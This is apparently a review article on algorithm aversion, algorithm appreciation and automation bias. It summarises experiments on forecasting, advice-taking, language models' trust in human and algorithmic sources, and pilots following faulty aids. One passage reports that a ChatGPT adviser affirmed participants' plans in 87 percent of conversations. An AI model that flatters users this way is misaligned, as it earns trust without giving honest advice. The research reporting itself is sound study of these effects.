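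Another article from Chicago Booth offers an explanation that could cover both findings. In it, Dietvorst suggests that people use human judgement by default and ask whether an algorithm would meet some performance target, when they should ask whether it would beat the human. In one study, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their target kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. On this view, people who see a model's errors learn that it falls short of their target, but they never hold their own forecasts to the same standard.

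### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people reject algorithms because they want to correct the inevitable errors, letting them make corrections should make them more willing to use one. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told all participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to take the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and 73 percent did so when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

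How much people could adjust the model hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47 percent chose a model they could not change, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People did not use the full adjustment they were allowed, and those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecast by 1.33 on average. People who could adjust the model also made smaller errors than those who could not, because more of them used it.

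An earlier version of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues reports a replication using the airline task with 1,040 people. The share choosing the model rose from 47 percent to 75 percent when people could adjust every forecast by up to 5 ranks, and to 77 percent when they could completely overrule 10 forecasts. But those allowed to overrule forecasts were no more accurate than those who could change nothing. Some made large changes that cancelled the benefit of using the model.

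The same version reports a two-round experiment on how people respond after seeing errors. In the first round, 818 participants either had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or could adjust them, and then learned how well they had done. Only those who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied with the process. Being able to adjust the forecasts also made people more willing to rely on the model entirely in the second round, which 30 percent of them chose to do, compared with 12 percent of the others.

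But in a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of a past participant with no expertise when they could modify them. A little control may therefore increase reliance on a poor adviser as easily as on a good one, so an organisation that offers it needs to know beforehand that its algorithm forecasts better than the people using it.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested letting people adjust a model's forecasts in combination with explaining the model to them. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model that was off by 80 bikes on average. Some could not change its forecasts, some could change them by up to 50 bikes, and some could use them however they liked. Half the conditions also included charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected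 the prediction.

| What participants received | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| Forecasts they could not change | 51.1% |
| Forecasts they could change by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% |
| No charts | 60.2% |
| Charts of how the model worked | 63.9% |

Only the effect of adjustment was statistically significant. People who saw the charts made slightly smaller errors (108.8 bikes against 115.9), but Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. Participants also saw the charts only once, before they knew that they would have to choose, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that accompany each forecast. The allowance of 50 bikes was generous given average demand of 190, so the result confirms that adjustment helps, but not that a tiny adjustment is enough. Remedies in general have had modest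 effects, averaging 0.23 standard deviations across 32 experiments (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025, *Interaction Context is Key*).

### Weaker and contrary results

The original paper already had evidence that the effect of seeing errors varies. In Study 3a, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a larger repeat because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results. In Study 3b, the drop was significant in this group too.

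In a flood-forecasting experiment, participants penalized an algorithm no more than a human expert for a bad forecast (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller 2023, *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*). Participants had to decide how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each of ten rounds, they estimated the water level, saw a forecast and revised their estimate. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but half the participants thought they came from an algorithm and half from a human expert. The first forecast was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30 percent of their starting tokens. The later forecasts were good.

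After the bad forecast, the weight people gave the advice changed by about the same amount in both groups. As good forecasts accumulated between the second and tenth rounds, that weight rose by roughly 0.3 more among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm than among those who thought it came from an expert.

The experiment is too small to rule out a substantial penalty, since only 87 people remained after exclusions. After accounting for initial expectations, Leffrang and colleagues estimated the algorithm's extra loss at 0.08, with a standard error of 0.13. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.33 to a gain of 0.18. A loss of 0.33 would be large, given that the average weight on advice was only 0.36. The later rise is also uncertain, and in one of the two analyses it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

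Participants in the two experiments also saw different kinds of error. The sandbag forecaster made one large mistake, and the screen displayed its average error over 34 earlier periods, so participants could recognise the mistake as unusual. The MBA model's predictions were off by more than 20 percentiles on average, and its errors in the practice cases were representative of its later ones. People may forgive an exceptional error but still reject a forecaster that is regularly inaccurate.

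People's reliance on an algorithm may also change over time. Leffrang and colleagues cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues in which people relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve. This fits the idea that people penalise algorithms partly because they expect them not to learn. Cade Massey, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, told Knowledge at Wharton that 20 minutes in a laboratory cannot show what happens after months with a driving app. His wife had long resisted the app Waze but objected less as its successes added up.

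### The effect of an all-or-nothing choice

Participants in the MBA experiment could not combine their judgement with the model's. This restriction can turn a slight preference for one's own judgement into complete rejection of the model. Someone who would ideally have given the model 45 percent of the weight had to give it none, and someone who expected to beat the model on two students had to abandon it for the other eight as well.

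The follow-up experiment with the mathematics test suggests that this matters a great deal. One group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked. Their final answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. If the two groups would otherwise have made similar forecasts, seeing the model's forecasts closed about 56 percent of the gap, although only 32 percent of people chose the model when doing so meant they had to use its forecasts unchanged. In the airline version, on the same assumption, seeing the forecasts closed 67 percent of the gap, and 47 percent of people chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts.

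Participants saw the model's forecast before forming their own and may have stayed close to it because it was the first number they saw, so these percentages don't exactly measure the weight they gave its advice. Still, most people seem willing to make considerable use of a model that they would refuse to follow completely. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's.

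However, the all-or-nothing format cannot by itself explain the main 2015 result, because every group in Study 1 faced the same choice and differed only in what they had seen beforehand. The format probably made the 40-point gap larger than it would have been with a sliding scale, but seeing the model's results still changed people's choices.

Some real decisions are all-or-nothing. A hospital either buys a prediction system or does not, and a passenger cannot partly follow a self-driving car's decisions. But a nurse or judge who reads a risk score can usually give it some weight, so the share of people who refused the MBA model is a poor guide to how often nurses or judges would ignore a score.

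## Song forecasts and the preference for algorithmic advice

People who would not stake a bonus on a model's forecasts may still adjust their own forecasts in response. In 2019 Logg and colleagues compared how far people move towards algorithmic and human advice. Everyone received the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people. They gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which Logg and colleagues called algorithm appreciation.

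### The same advice with two labels

Logg and colleagues used the average of earlier participants' answers as the advice. Because this average was calculated from people's answers, the experimenters could truthfully attribute the same number to either other people or an algorithm.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. On average, participants moved 30% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when they thought other people had made the estimate, and 45% when they thought an algorithm had.

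Other participants forecast where ten songs would rank on the next Billboard Hot 100, after seeing a graph of each song's past positions. In a third experiment, participants read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable Julia or Mike would find that person. Logg and colleagues chose this as the most subjective task they could think of, but participants still gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

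| Task | Participants | Weight when people gave the advice | Weight when an algorithm gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, repeated at a university | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A visual estimate, with the number of people behind the advice stated | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Labeling the adviser an algorithm increased the weight people gave its advice by 0.10 to 0.16. That is about as much as describing an adviser in terms that suggest high rather than low quality, for which *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found a difference of 0.16.

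Participants didn't know that both groups saw the same number, so they may reasonably have expected an algorithm to be more accurate than a few strangers. They preferred the algorithm's advice but still gave it too little weight. In the experiment with 671 people, the human advice supposedly came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. If participants had weighted every estimate equally, including their own, they would have given the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 314/315. They fell short of these weights by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

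Researchers in the field expected the opposite preference. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the attraction experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, who had a chance to win a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice. Participants had given it about 0.12 less. Senior researchers predicted no more accurately than graduate students. Logg and colleagues point out that other papers cite the 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, although it was about how people respond after seeing an algorithm err.

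### When one's own estimate is the alternative

Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 study to measure how much the preference weakens when people have to give up their own judgement. Their 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, without seeing any past results. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66 percent chose it when the alternative was their own.

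Participants in both groups had nearly the same confidence in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on the experimenters' scale). They had more confidence in the human forecast when it was their own (2.86) than when it was someone else's (2.53).

The descriptions also contributed to the 88 percent figure. The instructions called the algorithm a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, while the other person was just another participant. More people would probably have chosen a person with credentials.

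### National security professionals

The other exception was professional expertise. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probabilities of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017.

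The online workers again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so this experiment shows a general reluctance to take advice rather than a particular aversion to algorithms. Because of this reluctance, the professionals who received algorithmic advice made less accurate forecasts than the online workers who received it.

That comparison of accuracy depends on three events, and the advice was poor for one of them. It gave the cyber sanctions a 12 percent chance, but they came on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline. A professional who ignored that advice could have done better than a novice who followed it. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the professionals were on average seven years older. Still, the finding suggests that results for online workers may be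 a poor guide to how an analyst or a doctor treats advice in their own field.

### How both findings can be true

The same person can look averse to algorithms or appreciative of them depending only on the measure. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and another person's advice a weight of 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation. In an all-or-nothing choice like the one in the MBA experiment, they would probably keep their own estimate and look averse.

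This cannot be the whole explanation, because two-thirds of the participants in the airline task chose the algorithm over their own judgment. Logg and colleagues tested only people who had not seen the algorithm's results, so their findings are compatible with the loss of trust that Dietvorst and colleagues found after errors. But a track record doesn't always hurt an AI system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made AI advisers, but not human ones, more persuasive.

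Studies also differ in which human adviser they compare with the algorithm. People have much more reason to trust a close friend or a doctor than an anonymous participant. Logg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed friends over recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes. That need not be a mistake, since friends may know things about their taste that the system does not. When people prefer a doctor's advice, it is hard even to define what would count as a mistake, because nobody can say exactly how much weight one expert's opinion deserves.

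The kind of task also matters. In the question about Julia's date, participants predicted a stranger's romantic taste from a short description. They did not have to accept an algorithm's choice of partner for themselves. If they had been the ones going on the date, they might have cared more about whether the adviser understood them.

### When people want personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, generalized this idea about tasks. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

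MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks that meet both conditions, AI capability and little need for personal treatment. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending a film do not meet both, even where AI performs as well as people, because people want these judgements tailored to them as individuals. Running an experiment with human participants may need little personal treatment, but AI has not yet proved itself at it.

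Qin and colleagues tested the account on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including the experiments by Logg and by Dietvorst. They measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans divided by the standard deviation. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50). If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second.

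The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for all four combinations. The figures below leave out eight extreme results. The last column shows the range that should contain the effect in a new study 80 percent of the time.

| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Average d | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
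| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the account well, but individual studies vary much more. Even where both conditions hold, the range implies that roughly one new study in five would find a preference for humans. Qin and colleagues also tried sorting tasks by how analytical or how emotional they were, and neither predicted when people would prefer AI. This makes it less likely that any plausible pair of labels would have worked.

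A weakness is that coders, not the participants in the original studies, rated each task. A coder who thinks AI is better at forecasting sales may share the participants' preference, and the ratings would then partly restate what they are supposed to explain. People involved in the same task can also see it differently. MIT Sloan mentions a recruiter who regards ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants consider it very personal, so a single rating for "hiring" cannot describe both views.

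The meta-analysis also found that the preference for AI was stronger in studies where each participant judged only one source than in studies where participants judged both. That supports the idea that people favour an algorithm less when they have to compare it directly with a person, although 75 percent of participants in Logg and colleagues' test of this still chose an algorithm over another person as their adviser. The preference was also stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. Logg and colleagues measured behaviour, so their result does not just reflect people speaking well of algorithms.

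Qin and colleagues did not compare whether participants had seen errors or whether the human was an expert, so two of the explanations remain untested here. The studies they pooled also provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day, because they appeared between 2000 and 2022.

### A small average preference for humans

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled a similar amount of evidence on consumers (440 effect sizes from 76,142 people) and found an average d of −0.21, a mild preference for humans over AI. With an effect of that size, a response to AI would be more favourable than a response to a human about 44 percent of the time. Effects vary widely between studies. The effect in a new study should fall between −1.20 and 0.78 in 95 percent of cases, which implies that about a third of new studies would find a preference for AI.

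Responses to AI became less negative over the two decades that the studies cover, and consumers' judgements of its competence were close to neutral in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies. Some of the aversion in the older literature may therefore come from unfamiliar technology and artificial laboratory tasks.

Consumers were most negative in areas such as transport and public safety, and less so in business and management. This fits Qin and colleagues' account if people doubt that AI can drive or protect them as well as a human can. The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that consumers responded worst to robots. The results may differ because the studies covered different situations, since people expect different things of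 a robot that carries boxes and one that serves dinner. Neither average is a good guide to how people will react to a particular robot.

### Judging advice and acting on it

Another meta-analysis found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated its content, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans, but were more likely to adopt the human ones.

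The preference for humans was weaker when a decision felt distant from people's own lives, which may explain why this result differs from that of Logg and colleagues, whose participants acted on the advice by changing their estimates. Those participants were estimating things that had little to do with their own lives, such as a song's chart position or a stranger's weight, and the most they could lose was a small chance of winning $10. Laboratory studies of forecasting may therefore overstate how willing people would be to follow an algorithm about their own health or money.

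People can also trust an AI adviser more without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants divided a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as far more trustworthy than the human one (d = 0.92), but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

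This does not show that people ignored the AI. When advisers proposed an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so even people who followed their adviser closely would have donated similar sums. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. It affirmed the participant's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and an adviser who mostly agrees with people can earn high ratings without changing their decisions.

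### Language models that weigh human and algorithmic advice

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now combine information from people and from other software, so researchers have started giving them tests designed for people. As with people, the results depend on the task and on which sources of advice are compared.

In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 13 models and 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions and chose the better match for a given style. The models chose the AI's passage 29.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. Labeling the AI's passage "human" therefore raised the rate at which models chose it by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. Questions of literary style have no correct answer, so this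 strong preference may not carry over to forecasts.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four language models yes-or-no questions, most of them factual, and told them how others had answered. On a reading test, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5 percent of the time when nine human experts had supposedly agreed on it, but 16 percent of the time when nine language models had. Friends had about as much influence as language models, so being human did not by itself make a source more influential.

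Bajaj and Tiganj then compared the influence of one human with that of one language model. When a model changed its original answer, it moved towards a human expert's answer in 81 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the test, but towards a friend's in only 28 to 40 percent. These percentages cover only the 4 to 13 percent of answers that changed, probably those about which the model was least certain.

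Other experiments compare a model's reported trust with its behaviour. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had ChatGPT-4 combine two predictions and give each source a trust score. When both sources had made similarly large errors, labelling one as human lowered its weight by 1.5 points out of 100 compared with an unlabelled source, but did not significantly change its trust score. When both had made small errors, the label lowered the weight by 1.2 points and the trust score by 2.4. The mismatch between score and weight therefore appeared only when the errors were large, and a difference of one or two points in weight would hardly change a forecast.

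In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found a much larger gap. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. In an earlier study by Castelo and colleagues, people had shown the same preference on 77 percent of the tasks.

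The models then had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. For each of six tasks, they saw ten past predictions from each, along with the true outcomes. One source was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and the algorithm was the better source in half of the trials. A model that always chose the more accurate source would therefore have bet on the algorithm half the time. For predictions of student performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9 percent of the time. When Bo and colleagues gave both sources the names of algorithms, the models as a group did not consistently favour either one, so the words "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

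The models saw past results before betting but not before rating, so the gap between their ratings and bets mixes the effect of evidence with the difference between rating and choosing. Still, the gap runs opposite to the human pattern. People in the 2015 studies moved away from an algorithm after seeing its errors, while the models rated algorithms lower when they saw no track record and then bet on them too often when they saw one.

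Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. For a typical task, converting each sum of their reported coefficients, x, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives the following chances of betting on the better source.

| Model size | Better source | Correct bets, 2024 | Correct bets, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
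| Smaller | Human | 31% | 93% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
| Larger | Human | 68% | 96% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | Over 99% |

In 2024 a smaller model usually bet against a human who had been right nine times out of ten. By 2026 this error had almost disappeared, and the remaining advantage for algorithms was just short of statistical significance. The ratings also changed. The average gap between ratings of the algorithm and the human expert was close to zero, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. The newer models' ratings favour algorithms more than their bets do, the reverse of the 2024 result.

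## Flight simulators and errors made by following automation

People in the forecasting experiments only had to weigh one prediction at a time, but pilots use automation while they are busy flying. They have to notice when it misses a real fault or warns of one that does not exist. Automation bias includes omission errors, in which a pilot misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a pilot acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it.

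*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early example from a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 percent of them did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made that mistake.

### The simulated flight task

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a basic simulator with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Each of the 80 student participants made eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

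Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters warned students that the aid could fail in both ways and said the gauges and map were always accurate. Students could therefore have avoided every error by checking the gauges and map each time.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
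|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. (Elsewhere the report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, which would mean that they missed 35 percent.) The aided students followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in that analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

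In the 1999 paper, students did better over the whole task with the aid than without it. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. The abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only of the events where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said this gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. The aid would have done more harm than good only if the errors it caused were, on average, at least 1.8 times as harmful as the errors it prevented. That might be true in a real cockpit, where shutting down a working engine is far worse than reporting a position late.

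The participants were also students earning course credit, and an aid that fails on 12 of 100 events would be a poor one. But professional pilots make these errors too. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a later study by Mosier and others found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Why people follow a faulty aid

One explanation is that people follow automation to save effort. In *Automation Bias*, their study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues treat automated cues as a shortcut that replaces an active search for information. Checking a gauge takes work, and the automated prompt is usually right. The flight task supports this explanation only in part. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as the others did, reported as much effort and were no better with the joystick. If they saved effort on the gauges,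 they did not notice it or use it for flying. However, no student tried the task both ways, so none could compare the effort with and without the aid.

People may also treat the machine as an authority and believe it over a gauge that contradicts it. The students underestimated how often the aid announced events, putting it at 81 percent when the true figure was 94 percent, and all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. But students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors.

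Jovchevski and colleagues describe two other studies by Skitka's group that may explain when authority matters. When information contradicting the computer was in plain view, a belief that computers are superior strongly predicted who would obey it. The link was weak when people had to look for the information, perhaps because those who never looked did not have to decide whether to believe it.

A third possible cause is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little. They found that it occurs when a manual task competes with the automated one for attention, as the joystick did with the gauges. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Competing tasks cannot be the only cause of automation bias, because a review by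 Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace.

The same review found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied; occasional failures give people a reason to keep checking the automation.

Finally, an aid may make people feel less responsible. People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. An aid might have the same effect as another group member. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after flying,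 so those who had stopped watching the gauges may have been describing what they had done.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, but complacency is a failure of monitoring, while automation bias is a way of making decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, which resembles complacency, people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, they follow the system even though they know about the contrary evidence.

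A pilot shows the weak form by shutting down an engine on a computer's advice without checking the engine instruments, and the strong form by checking them, seeing that the other engine is on fire and obeying anyway. Skitka and colleagues scored which buttons students pressed, which doesn't distinguish the two forms. A reminder to check the instruments can help only with the weak form. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases in which the operator had no contrary evidence or had an unreasonable workload. Those errors are the fault of whoever designed the system or the job.

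### Accountability

Mosier and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. Accountability should make people check more if they relax because the aid seems to be responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. These findings do not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check the instruments.

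*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 52 students. In a simulated combat task, they used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. Each of the four combinations of aid and accountability had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating. Professional pilots may also have less room to improve, because they already answer for the safety of a flight.

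### A second crew member

Organisations often respond to the risk of automation bias by adding another person. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this approach with the same flight task. According to the NASA report, 144 students flew as 48 solo crews and 48 two-person crews. In each pair, both students had to monitor the instruments and the aid, but only the pilot used the joystick and buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

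The pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. Across all crews, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six.

That result is striking because two independent observers should miss far fewer events than one observer. If each person misses 31 percent of the unannounced events (1.85 out of 6), both should miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time (0.31 × 0.31). The average number missed would then fall from 1.85 to about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have detected a reduction of that size, but it might not have detected a reduction of half an event.

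However, the two students were not independent, because they watched the same screen and waited for the same prompts. When the aid stayed silent, it gave neither of them a reason to look up. Each could also assume that the other was watching, and the co-pilot had arithmetic to do. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a busy person who has no information of their own, which is a common arrangement but not the only one. NASA ran a similar simulation with two-pilot crews and found that professionals also made these errors, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

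Skitka and colleagues also varied the training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt. Students who were taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as anyone else, because a wrong instruction gave them something to question, while a silent aid gave them no cue. Some laws now rely on this kind of awareness in human overseers, although its benefit here was modest.

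### Aircraft identification by cadets and the public

Wrongly following automated systems and wrongly rejecting them have both led to deaths in war. In 2003 operators of the American Patriot missile system followed its mistaken classifications, and three aircrew on their own side died. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system. The researchers tested the same people for both errors.

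Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Each person judged ten aircraft, and the main results come from the five easier ones, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

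Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

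The percentages are shares of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed a wrong recommendation. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, still less than half the public's rate, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice round.

The third row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But each person had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets, whether or not the advice contradicted anyone. The totals in the table are almost the same, so they seem to include people who were right, heard the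 AI agree and kept their answer, which is not aversion.

For a rough correction, suppose that half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice and that their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice. The AI would then have correctly contradicted them about 59 times. They changed their answer in about 29 of those trials and rejected the advice in the other 30. The same calculation for the public, who were right 52 percent of the time in practice, gives about 300 rejections of correct advice. Both groups would still have rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, but the cadets' counts would be 30 and 20 instead of 229 and 20.

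Even those rejections may have little to do with the advice coming from an algorithm. Members of the public changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (12.1 percent) as after advice from a human analyst (11.1 percent), and the cadets' rates were also similar (6.5 and 6.1 percent). People mostly kept their first answer whether an AI or a human disagreed with it, much like the national security professionals who gave little weight to any advice about their forecasts.

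Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets less prone to automation bias. The cadets did take account of how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), while the description made almost no difference to the public. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The public also took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. In addition, the public's practice scores were little better than chance. People who are guessing have less reason to defend a first answer, and the statistical adjustment for practice scores may not fully remove that difference.

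### When correcting an error takes work

The aircraft task made it equally easy to accept or reject advice, but in most offices rejecting it takes longer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants marked each figure in ten tables as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to type in the right value for each figure they marked as incorrect.

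Participants who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as wrong. They overlooked more errors, as the effort-saving account predicts, but also made fewer needless changes to correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, although the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people less willing to dispute the AI, but having to find the right value may also have shown some of them that the AI's figure was already correct.

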